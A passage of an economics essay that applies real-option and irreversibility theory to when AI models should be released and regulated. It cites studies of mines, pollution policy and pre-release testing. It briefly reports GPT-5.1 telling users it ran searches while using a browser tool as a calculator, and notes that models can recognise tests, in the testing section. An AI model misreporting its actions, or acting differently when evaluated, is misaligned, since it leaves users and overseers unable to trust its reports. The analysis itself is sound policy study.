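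*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) recommends that analysts use only the real-option value, partly because the quasi-option value stays the same however much one gains by acting today. Traeger agrees that the real-option value is the simpler rule, but he thinks the quasi-option approach better shows what the owner is trading off. For an AI release, separate figures for the quasi-option value and the cost of delay seem useful, because a single net figure would not show which had changed. A developer can raise the quasi-option value by designing tests that reveal more, while the cost of delay depends mostly on the market.

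### Do firms behave this way?

In *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, Harchaoui and Lasserre (1995) tested the theory on Canadian copper mines. Mines are a good subject because their owners can hardly move the equipment elsewhere, and because the copper price is by far the largest uncertainty once geologists have measured the deposit. The data covered 60 large investments by 38 firms between 1955 and 1980, each a new mine or an expansion of more than 20%. The data also included, for each investment, up to six earlier years in which the firm could have gone ahead but didn't, for a total of 355 observations.

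According to the theory, a firm should invest when the copper price reaches its average cost multiplied by a markup, again β/(β − 1). Harchaoui and Lasserre calculated the markup for each year from the copper prices known by then. They then tested whether firms had required a higher price to invest when the markup was higher. That price should have risen in proportion to the markup if firms followed option theory, and the markup should have had no effect if they followed the usual NPV rule.

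The markup had a clear effect in all three versions of the test, so the test rejected the NPV rule. Firms' responses were also close enough to proportional in the two versions that averaged over future outcomes. The responses were not close enough in the third version, which used the no-risk method from finance, but that version relied on a further assumption that the data contradicted. The average predicted markup ranged from about 43% to 100% across the versions. In the published article, Harchaoui and Lasserre (2001) used the finance method and found the mines' decisions compatible with the theory's trigger price.

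This is good evidence that firms with their own money at stake demand more than a positive NPV, but the sample contains only investments that firms eventually made, so it omits deposits that nobody developed. Harchaoui and Lasserre also ignored the time it takes to build a mine. In *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, a study of new copper mines in the United States, Marmer and Slade (2018) note that long construction times can reverse the prediction that uncertainty discourages investment. A firm that starts to build only after the price has risen may miss the good years, so the prospect of good news can affect the decision after all.

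### From copper to an AI release

The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up an option it cannot get back, and it should count the value of that option as a cost of release. If it hosts the model instead, it keeps part of the option. Under the bad news principle, a test is worth waiting for only if its result could weigh against release, so a test that could only show the model to be more useful than expected gives no reason to delay.

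The numbers are much harder to carry over to a new AI model, because its hazards, unlike copper, have no market price. Option pricing requires a traded asset, or a combination of them, whose value moves exactly with that of the project. Pindyck warned that there may be none for a new product unrelated to existing ones. One can still average over possible outcomes, but he pointed out that there is then no theory for choosing the correct discount rate. An AI company might find shares whose prices roughly follow its expected revenue, but no share price follows the chance that its model will help someone break into a hospital's network.

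The uncertainty also differs. In McDonald and Siegel's model, the owner knows the project's current value, but new shocks keep changing it indefinitely. The company with a finished AI model does not know what a release is worth today, because it does not yet know everything the model can do. Testing reduces that ignorance, though after a while further tests will probably teach the company little. A calculation with a few possible test results, like the widget example, describes this better than the threshold formula, which needs a volatility figure that would be little more than a guess for an AI hazard.

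In most real-options models, whoever holds the option also bears the loss if the investment turns out badly. Many of the harms from an AI model would fall on other people. Suppose that six months of tests would cost the company 20 in lost revenue and its customers 15 in lost use. The tests have a 5% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise make the release a net loss of 1,000 for everyone together, including 100 for the company. For the company, testing would avoid an expected loss of 5 but cost 20, so it releases the model without testing. For everyone together, testing would avoid an expected loss of 50 and cost 35, so the company should have waited.

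*Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* reaches a similar result for natural resources, where private decision makers invest more than is best for society. McDonald and Siegel avoided the problem in their canal example by giving the decision to a government and including the lost recreation in the cost. A company would count the harm to others only if it had to pay for it. If it were liable for the full 1,000 in the example, its expected mistake would rise from 5 to 50 and it would wait, provided it could afford to pay.

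## The case for releasing in order to learn

Suppose a company has finished an AI model and worries mainly about how millions of people will use it. Students might stop writing their own essays, or fraudsters might find a use that no tester had thought of. If such harms appear only in use, six more months of testing will leave the company facing the same decision with the same knowledge. It will have accepted the losses from delay for nothing, and any harm will be discovered six months later than it could have been.

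In the two-period land example, preserving the land was worth 70 because the planner would learn its value whatever she did. If she can learn it only by developing, preserving is worth just 50. Developing is still worth 55, so she develops. The quasi-option value of 20 disappears, even though the land's value is as uncertain as before and development is just as permanent.

### How much development it takes to learn

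Freeman and, independently, the economists J. R. Miller and F. Lad made this argument in 1984. Fisher and Hanemann conceded the point in their reply and thought it too obvious to need algebra.

They distinguished dependent from independent learning by whether the research could go ahead without the development. If it could, the learning was independent, even if someone had to plan and pay for the research programme.

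Fisher and Hanemann also argued that the practical importance of Freeman's point depends on whether development is the only way to get the information, and on how much development it takes. Their example of dependent learning was oil off the coast of California. A company must drill to find out whether a structure under the seabed holds oil in commercial quantities, but it can start with exploratory wells. They thought such cases were uncommon because biologists can study a plant without clearing the land, but this reasoning applies poorly to AI. An AI developer often doesn't know how its own product will behave among its users, and finding that out is more like drilling for oil than studying a plant.

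How much land the planner must develop in order to learn matters a great deal. Suppose she can learn the land's value by developing a tenth of it. That tenth is worth 5.5, a tenth of 55. The nine tenths she keeps until she learns the value are worth 63, nine tenths of 70. The total is 68.5, close to the 70 she would get if she could learn without developing any land. If she had to develop half the land to learn anything, the total would be 62.5, and if she had to develop all of it, 55.

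Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. If so, dependent learning justifies a token development but is not by itself a reason to develop the rest at once. Fisher and Hanemann expected that the returns to learning from further development would often diminish less sharply, so the best trial might be any size from a token development to the whole.

### When time alone is the teacher

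Economists who model AI regulation disagree about speed mostly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

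The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely people think one is. In the simplest version of the model, a planner should switch a sector to the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where Q_N and Q_O are the outputs of the new and old technologies. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the loss from being unable to switch back, which is the old technology's output forever, plus the continuing damage minus the new technology's output. The damage is δ times the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and the g's are the two growth rates.

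The best plan is to adopt the technology gradually. The planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds others, usually at an increasing pace, as she comes to think a disaster less likely. Faster growth in the new technology can make slower adoption optimal, because the potential damage grows with the technology's capabilities. A short delay also sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

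In a numerical example in the working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), the technology has a 20% initial chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and a sector has a 50% chance of being able to switch back. The planner's estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster.

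In the slower-growing case, the formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years. These timescales are much longer than companies have taken to adopt chatbots, partly because the model assumes that the two technologies start out equally good. The more important assumption is that the planner learns at the same rate whether every sector uses the new technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity and thought it reasonable, since people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But they acknowledged in the working paper that early adoption "may facilitate learning", and that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

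### When only use is the teacher

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls their assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with the opposite assumption, that harms are discovered only through use. In his model (*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, 2024), a planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that she discovers this during the first period equals the share of the economy using it then, so full adoption would reveal whether AI is harmful.

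Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period at full adoption and, if harmful, also does damage of 4. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who could never learn whether AI is harmful would adopt it only if she put the chance of harm below 25%. Suppose she puts it at one in three. Full adoption then loses 0.33 on average in the first period, but she learns from it whether to continue. If she can withdraw AI on bad news, the second period is worth 0.6 today, which is a two-in-three chance of a benefit of 1, multiplied by 0.9. The expected gain over both periods is 0.27, so she should adopt AI everywhere immediately, despite the expected first-period loss. This remains true as long as the chance of harm is below about 39%.

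If a laboratory could give her the same answer without any adoption, she would do better to wait, because she would still collect the 0.6 and would avoid the first-period loss. Advocates of release must therefore show both that use is informative and that no other source of information would involve a smaller loss.

The result changes again if the planner cannot withdraw AI from anyone who has adopted it. If she puts the chance of harm at one in three, she now adopts no AI. At 20%, she would adopt it everywhere if she expected to learn nothing, but because she can learn, she adopts it in only about 69% of the economy and keeps it out of the rest if the news is bad. At 26%, she would not adopt it if she could not learn, but being able to learn leads her to try it in a little under half of the economy.

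The table shows how learning changes first-period adoption, compared with adoption by a planner who cannot learn. Here, an optimist would adopt AI based on today's beliefs and a pessimist would not.

| How the planner learns | If she can withdraw AI | If she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a moderate pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

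The usual case for waiting is the lower right-hand cell. The case for release is strongest in the upper left.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in the world, but less well for products that people respond to by changing their behaviour. An AI tutor, for example, might look harmless in a trial but leave students with less reason to study once everyone has one. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his study, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning during the pause.

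Schools are also Acemoglu and Lensman's example of irreversibility. They suggest that once pupils everywhere use language models, nobody may be able to reverse this even if it clearly harms learning. If both sides are right, a government must introduce AI tutors to discover the harm and cannot remove them afterwards. It would do best to introduce them in only some schools. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans similarly recommends many small experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

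He had in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his result holds only if such harms are bearable. If the damage in the example were 100 instead of 4, the planner should adopt AI to learn from it only if she put the chance of harm below about 2%, even though she could withdraw it afterwards.

### How small a trial will do

In Gans's model, a trial on 1% of the economy has a 1% chance of revealing a harm. This makes small trials look nearly useless, which seems too pessimistic for a product that can reach a million people in a pilot. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, let the planner choose the size of the trial and assume that the planner learns the most from the first users.

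There are N people in the population, and a trial on κ of them is certain to produce information. A smaller trial on n people produces it with probability (n/κ)^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. When the planner expects a full release to do more harm than good on today's evidence, the best trial size is

n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. Λ compares what the information is worth later with what the trial costs now. It is the expected gain per person from a release that goes ahead only on good results, divided by the expected loss from each trial user, with weights for the importance of the two periods.

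Suppose a trial on 10% of the population would be sure to give the planner the information she needs, α is 0.5, and Λ is 0.1. She should then test the product on 2.5% of the population, which gives her a 50% chance of getting that information. If Λ were 0.2, she should test it on the full 10%. As α approaches zero, a trial on a few users becomes as informative as one on the whole population, which is what Freeman assumed.

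An unregulated developer runs too large a trial or none at all, because it bears little of the harm and tends to be more optimistic about the risk than the planner. Making the developer liable for the damage would solve the problem if everyone agreed about the odds, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases anyway. A tax in advance would have to depend on the developer's private beliefs, and the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour direct control in two stages. The regulator first allows a full release or limits the developer to a trial, then approves or withdraws the product based on the results.

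They report that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026, Anthropic did much the same with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model.

All of this assumes that the developer can withdraw the product after the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so a regulator allows products with a positive expected value and forbids the rest. This leaves out the most useful arrangement for AI, in which the trial is reversible and the full release is not. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first host the model for a limited group, then decide whether to publish them.

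*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the same idea to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company can deploy it now, wait, or pay for a pilot. If it waits, it can still deploy later but learns nothing about its own organisation. A pilot also keeps that option open and makes it more valuable. The paper repeats a caution from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the losses are limited and the later decision is still open. An AI trial can fail the first condition if a single trial user could do unlimited harm, and the second if the company has already promised the product to its customers.

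### A cap that moves with the evidence

Society can learn from use and from the passage of time at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm learns more as the scale rises, and also as time passes at a given scale. Scale and time can interact, since some side effects might appear only after many people have used a product for a long time. Neither a large, brief release nor a small, long one would reveal such effects.

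The technology is either good or bad for society, and its effect grows with scale. The firm also gains from a good technology and loses from a bad one, but it gives more weight to the gains than society does, or less to the losses. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, who is unsure what else the firm knows and exactly what it wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may have scaled up by each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast she would scale up the technology herself, given what she knows. She raises it as reassuring evidence arrives, whether from the passage of time or from use of the technology, and stops raising it if the evidence turns bad. Below the cap, the firm may do as it likes and pays no tax.

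They prove that this policy is "robust", meaning that no other policy has a better worst case across everything the firm might know and want. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can beat the regulator's own plan, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that plan. The speed limit guarantees a result at least as good, because the firm can depart from the plan only by going more slowly, and when it chooses to do so, society is no worse off on average.

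A firm might go more slowly than the cap allows even if a further step looks profitable today. It cannot undo the step, so holding back preserves the option of staying small if bad news arrives later, though the firm loses some gains if the technology turns out well. This is Arrow and Fisher's reason for preserving land, except that here a private firm holds the option. Society has at least as much reason as the firm to want the firm to keep that option, because society's losses from a bad technology are larger, relative to its gains from a good one, than the firm's are. The regulator therefore doesn't need to set a minimum speed.

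The policy is also "time-consistent", which means that the regulator never has good reason to abandon it halfway, because she can never find another policy for the remaining periods that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may alter its behaviour to influence the next set. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust policy with this property.

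The theorem gives a form for regulation but leaves the actual speed open. It also requires the regulator to see how far the firm has scaled up and to be able to stop it, and it doesn't cover a firm that profits from the harm itself. Judging the speed so far, Koh and Sanguanmoo lean towards release. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. This is fair evidence about the systems of those years but weaker evidence about the next ones, since things could have gone well even if the odds were poor.

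### When nobody knows what the extra time will buy

Waiting can reveal a danger and also give researchers time to reduce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when this second benefit is included. But the value of the time depends on how productive the research is, which nobody has measured. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes up this problem in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). He studies the pace of development inside a laboratory, which raises the same question of what can be learned from a delay.

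The laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models stronger, and safety research. The catastrophe in question is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its chance per month, or hazard, is

(danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A regulator wants to promise that the hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late, a year being roughly the lead over a rival.

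Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario, 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it nearly six times. In Gan's central case, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the work takes about 17 months in total. The permitted delay brings the time available to 30 months. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the central case, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the time limit.

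One policy that can keep them is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. This works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the central case. At that productivity, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

If nobody learns anything from safety research during a pause, and development then resumes along the same path at the same pace, the pause can only add danger, because the current model stays in operation for longer. This is the release advocate's argument in another setting. Gan finds an exception, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory may then pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In his scenario, a one-year pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points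 even if nobody learns anything.

A laboratory might also learn more by continuing first, since stronger models could make safety research more productive. Gan examines a case in which research is three times as productive by the end of development, and half of what researchers learned from the earliest models has lost its value. The best time for a year's pause is then about nine months into development, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. If early knowledge keeps its value, an immediate pause is best. The numbers rest on judgment rather than measurement, but in this case continuing in order to learn brings only a small gain, even under favourable assumptions.

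### Shipping products in order to learn

In a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected serious risks in cybersecurity and biology and believed that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn."

Holden Karnofsky gives a more careful version of this view in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He proposes that companies treat their safety rules as they treat their products, by putting out a rough version early and improving it. Some companies have published commitments to add specified protections if tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability. Google DeepMind called its first such framework exploratory, and OpenAI marked its own "Beta". Karnofsky thinks that critics should worry less about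 how rough these documents are and more about how often the companies revise them. Mature risk management took decades in other industries, and he doubts that AI will allow so much time. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

Karnofsky wants companies to publish rules early, and a company can rewrite its rules far more easily than it can recall a model's weights. His argument therefore supports releasing a model early only if the developer can correct it as easily as it could rewrite rules. He also observed that companies had so far published few revisions to their rules. This is a problem for any policy of learning by release, which works only if someone acts on the lessons.

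Karnofsky also points out that there may be no solid evidence on questions such as how much AI could help someone make a biological weapon until systems that clearly pose the risk exist, and that by then the danger may be considerable. This supports release less than it might seem to, because once a company has trained such a model, its own staff and outside experts can study it without the company releasing it. Only some of what is left to learn after that depends on release.

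### What tests before release can now find

How much remains depends partly on how good the tests are. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that most tests before release reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too few situations, mostly untypical ones, and a model can generally recognise them as tests. This weakness helps the case for release.

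Their remedy, which OpenAI now uses, is to take real conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off before a reply, and have the new model write that reply. They can then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of known kinds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They fixed their predictions for one model, GPT-5.4, before seeing any data from its actual use.

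Where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, Williams and colleagues had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of deliberately challenging prompts, the older kind of test, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The older test left a developer largely ignorant of how common a problem would be, as advocates of release maintain, but the better test removed much of that ignorance without a release.

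The method can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. AlgeriaTech reports that GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while telling users it was running searches, a problem that none of OpenAI's existing test categories covered. Williams and colleagues analysed the models before GPT-5.4 only in retrospect, so the case mainly shows what replayed conversations could have caught.

Rare faults are harder to detect this way. OpenAI also replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a fault that occurs in 3 conversations out of 100,000. For a fault that occurs once in a million, the chance is only about 10%, even though it would occur about a hundred times in a hundred million conversations. The method is also harder to apply to models that act as agents, because a realistic test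 must imitate the files, websites and other services that the agent would use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and to attacks by hired experts.

Replaying conversations involves both dependent and independent learning. OpenAI had to release its earlier models to collect the conversations, but it could use them to test the new model before releasing it. For a company with a long record of hosted releases, much of what was once dependent learning has become independent, and waiting for such a test can have quasi-option value. A company with no earlier users gets less from the method, though public collections of conversations are a partial substitute.

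Replayed conversations cannot show how people will change their behavior in response to a new model, because the user's side is fixed and was written to an older, perhaps weaker one. The student who gives up writing essays and the fraudster with a new idea will not appear in them. To learn about such people, a developer still needs real users. It can start with a limited hosted release, which it can stop if it notices the harm in time.

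## The case that restrictions are hard to reverse too

A government that forbids companies to release AI models until they pass a year of tests also makes a commitment. Companies set up testing departments, investors put their money elsewhere, and the lost year can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small. Opponents of early restrictions argue that the 1974 reasoning therefore applies to restrictions as well. If a rule is hard to repeal and people will soon know more, the government has a reason to postpone the rule. Economists first compared the two kinds of irreversibility in studies of climate policy.

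### Lasting pollution and wasted equipment

Environmental policy often involves both lasting pollution and spending that nobody can recover. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. But an electricity company that installs scrubbers to remove pollutants from a power station's exhaust cannot get its money back if scientists later find the pollutants harmless.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, set these two irreversibilities against each other. A society that expects to learn might emit less today in case the damage is permanent, or invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves useless. If it could recover everything it spent on control, the prospect of learning would lower today's emissions, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would have predicted. Once part of the spending is sunk, the prospect of learning can push emissions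 either way. (Alistair and David Ulph showed a year later that it can raise them even without sunk equipment.)

A small example shows how either effect can outweigh the other. A country can fit filters to its factories now or in ten years. The filters cost 120, have no resale value, and stop all pollution from then on. The pollution has an even chance of being harmful, and scientists will find out within the ten years. If it is harmful, the first ten years' emissions will do damage of 100 and later emissions will do damage of 300. Without discounting, fitting the filters now costs 120 and never fitting them costs 200 on average. Waiting costs 110 on average, with 50 from expected damage and 60 from the even chance of paying 120 later.

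The country should therefore wait, because the expected loss from waiting is 50 in permanent damage, while the expected loss from acting now is 60 in wasted spending on filters. If it could resell unneeded filters for half their price, the expected waste would fall to 30 and it should fit them now. If it could instead clean up the first ten years' pollution for 20, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 10, which would strengthen the case for waiting. The country has to estimate both losses before choosing, because it can't infer which is larger from the fact that both are irreversible.

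### When to adopt a costly policy

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, treated environmental policy as a real option, which society uses up when it adopts the policy. Society also gains a "sunk benefit", because it avoids adding to a stock of pollution that decays only slowly. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it overstates the policy's value by ignoring the lost option and understates it by ignoring the sunk benefit.

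In his simplest model, each ton of pollution in the environment costs society θ a year. The cost θ moves randomly, as a project's value does in McDonald and Siegel's model, with no upward or downward trend. The pollution decays at a rate d a year, and r is the discount rate. A ton emitted today does harm worth θ/(r + d), so a ton emitted every year for ever does harm worth θ/[r(r + d)]. If it costs k to stop that yearly ton permanently, society should adopt the policy when θ reaches

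θ* = β/(β − 1) × k × r × (r + d).

The last three terms give the level at which the usual rule would recommend the policy. The first term is the markup for uncertainty, which is the same as for a factory or a mine.

In Pindyck's example, a policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year, so k, the cost per ton of annual emissions, is about $6,667. The annual cost of each ton of pollution, θ, is now $20 and has a volatility of 20%. The discount rate is 4% and the decay rate 2%. The policy's benefits are worth $2.5 billion, $0.5 billion more than its cost, but the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so society should wait until θ reaches $32. The table gives the threshold for other cases at the same discount rate.

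| Decay of the pollutant | No uncertainty | 20% volatility | 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | $16 | $32 | $60 |
| None | $11 | $21 | $40 |

A permanent pollutant justifies earlier action because each ton does harm for longer. But the markup for uncertainty is the same in both rows, and doubling volatility from 20% to 40% raises the threshold by more than permanence lowers it. Permanence matters more in another version, where damage rises with the square of the stock and nobody can predict the stock exactly. In one such case, society should act when the stock reaches 6.7 million tons if the pollutant never decays, and 13.1 million tons if it decays at 2% a year.

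In all of Pindyck's models, more uncertainty leads to later or smaller action. He explains that adopting the policy commits a society for the whole future, while waiting a little longer adds only the emissions of that short time. When he let society cut emissions in stages, greater uncertainty made the initial cut smaller. He also warned that the result depends on how far policies commit a society to future costs, and that his assumption that all costs are sunk "may be extreme".

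Later work has mostly included both effects and compared their size. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, counts both sunk costs and political inflexibility as economic irreversibility, and reports that it often outweighs the irreversibility of the environmental damage. He later re-examined this result for damage that begins at an avoidable tipping point. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small, because the two kinds of irreversibility work in opposite directions.

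### The option not to legislate

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) uses real options to argue against passing AI laws early. He argues that in a new market, a widening gap between technology and the law is often a reason to wait, though people often take it as a reason for legislators to hurry. A regulator who has not yet acted holds an option to act later, once it is clearer where the problems are, and a hasty rule gives up some of that flexibility.

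This argument is strongest when existing law already covers much of the harm. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. He also points to consumer protection and product recall powers, and to many court cases on algorithmic discrimination. In terms of the filters example, he thinks the expected loss from waiting is small and the expected waste from a badly aimed law is large.

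California's SB 1047 shows how quickly a legal threshold can become outdated. Winter and Bullock (2026) recall in *Radical Optionality* that the bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Legislators passed it in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending under $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, correcting the threshold would have taken another bill and many months.

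The same slowness also weakens Rinehart's case, because an option is worth little if it cannot be used in time. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023. A legislature that struggles to repeal bad laws can also seldom pass good ones at short notice, so a decision to wait may last much longer than anyone intended.

Waiting also makes sense only if later action can still help, and no later law could bring back the copies of an open-weight model. Rinehart writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. That is reasonable only if someone can still stop the harm after detecting it.

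Keeping the option open also creates uncertainty for companies, as Rinehart acknowledges. Bernanke's reasoning suggests that a company that doesn't know what rules it will face may put off building a data centre or a product. A legislature that waits in order to protect innovation could therefore slow some of it down. Rinehart answers that badly designed state laws, passed quickly to give companies certainty, could leave everyone worse off than before.

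### Keeping the best models open

By August 2025, two large American developers of open-weight models had become more cautious. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-OSS two days before its stronger, closed GPT-5. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested it might charge for access to its most capable future ones. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, opposes this pattern of releasing open models only when they are weaker than the best closed ones.

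The author accepts that people can misuse open models more easily, can sometimes remove their safeguards with trivial effort, and may find it impossible to withdraw them. But if businesses and public agencies build their work around a few companies' hosted models, they will depend on those companies as they already do on a handful of search engines and cloud services, and that dependence is also hard to undo. With an open model, a hospital could inspect the system before using it, adapt it to its own patients, and keep their records on its own computers. Developers had already shared over 140,000 variants of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Holding back stronger models means losing the experiments people would have done with them in the meantime.

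These losses are real, but they are easier to limit than the loss of control over published weights. A company cannot close a model after publishing its weights, but if it keeps the model closed this year, it can still publish it next year, and its customers can then begin to move away from the hosted service.

The essay's main proposal is to permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is enough confidence in the evidence of harm. In 2025 the author thought even the best models gave criminals and terrorists only negligible advantages. By April 2026 Winter and Bullock could point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Anthropic still controlled access to the model when people learned what it could do. If Anthropic had published the weights first, the same evidence would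 have come too late to prevent the release.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares the expected costs of wrongly blocking a technology and wrongly allowing one. If one mistake has a far higher expected cost, the regulator should guard against it at once. If the costs are closer, she should wait and monitor. But if the evidence cannot distinguish safe technologies from dangerous ones, no range of costs justifies waiting and she should avoid the costlier mistake, so weak evidence alone is not a reason to permit a release.

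The AI Frontiers essay does allow some checks. If necessary, its author would require developers of the most capable models to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes, and document their decision. This form of ex-ante assurance would delay a release by however long the evaluation takes. The remaining disagreement with moderate supporters of waiting is mostly about what to do when the evaluators are unsure.

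### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose "radical optionality", in which governments keep the option to regulate by avoiding restrictive rules for now while quickly building up their ability to write and enforce good ones. Regulatory regimes are hard to change once they are in place, so fixing the rules too early is risky. But recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will not be ready.

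They recommend reporting duties for developers, protection for employees who report dangers, more government testing, better security against theft of model weights, and higher pay and faster hiring for technical staff. The burden on companies can be small. They estimate that one reporting rule, which the US government proposed and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

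"Radical" refers to how much they think governments should spend. They argue that if AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a 5% chance that a programme helps would justify its cost many times over. They worry more about slowing innovation than about wasting public money.

They also want rules that are easier to revise. A legislature can write a rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability, and it can let an agency update definitions, which an agency can do faster. These measures would have prevented much of the trouble with SB 1047's fixed threshold. They would also weaken democratic control somewhat, because unelected officials would make more of the decisions.

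Laws against regulation can be hard to reverse too. In 2025 Congress considered a bill with a provision that would have stopped American states from enforcing laws on AI for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it because they thought Congress would be unlikely to reverse it or to replace state rules with federal ones. Someone who objects to early AI laws because they are hard to repeal should have the same worry about a ten-year ban on enforcing them.

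Libertarians object that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026), in a shorter statement of the proposal, concedes that he can't rule this out, but thinks companies might prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish its opponents.

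For those who want stricter rules, the recommended measures fall short because they would not themselves stop a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights. A government might spend three years hiring experts and in that time lose some of the choices they were meant to advise on. The strategy also has no equivalent of Pindyck's threshold for deciding when the government should use its new capacity. Bullock replies that those who want stricter rules should still prefer his proposal to the status quo. This limited claim seems right, since better-informed officials would be useful with or without stricter rules.

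### When irreversibility should count

The word "irreversible" may seem useless if every side can apply it to its own losses. Sunstein (2008) takes this problem seriously in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Time runs in only one direction, so any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon cannot work during the same hours, and if a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody can use that oil in the years when it would have been available. Sunstein had already argued in *Paralyzing Principle* that a regulator who tried to guard against every risk would have to forbid every possible step, including doing nothing.

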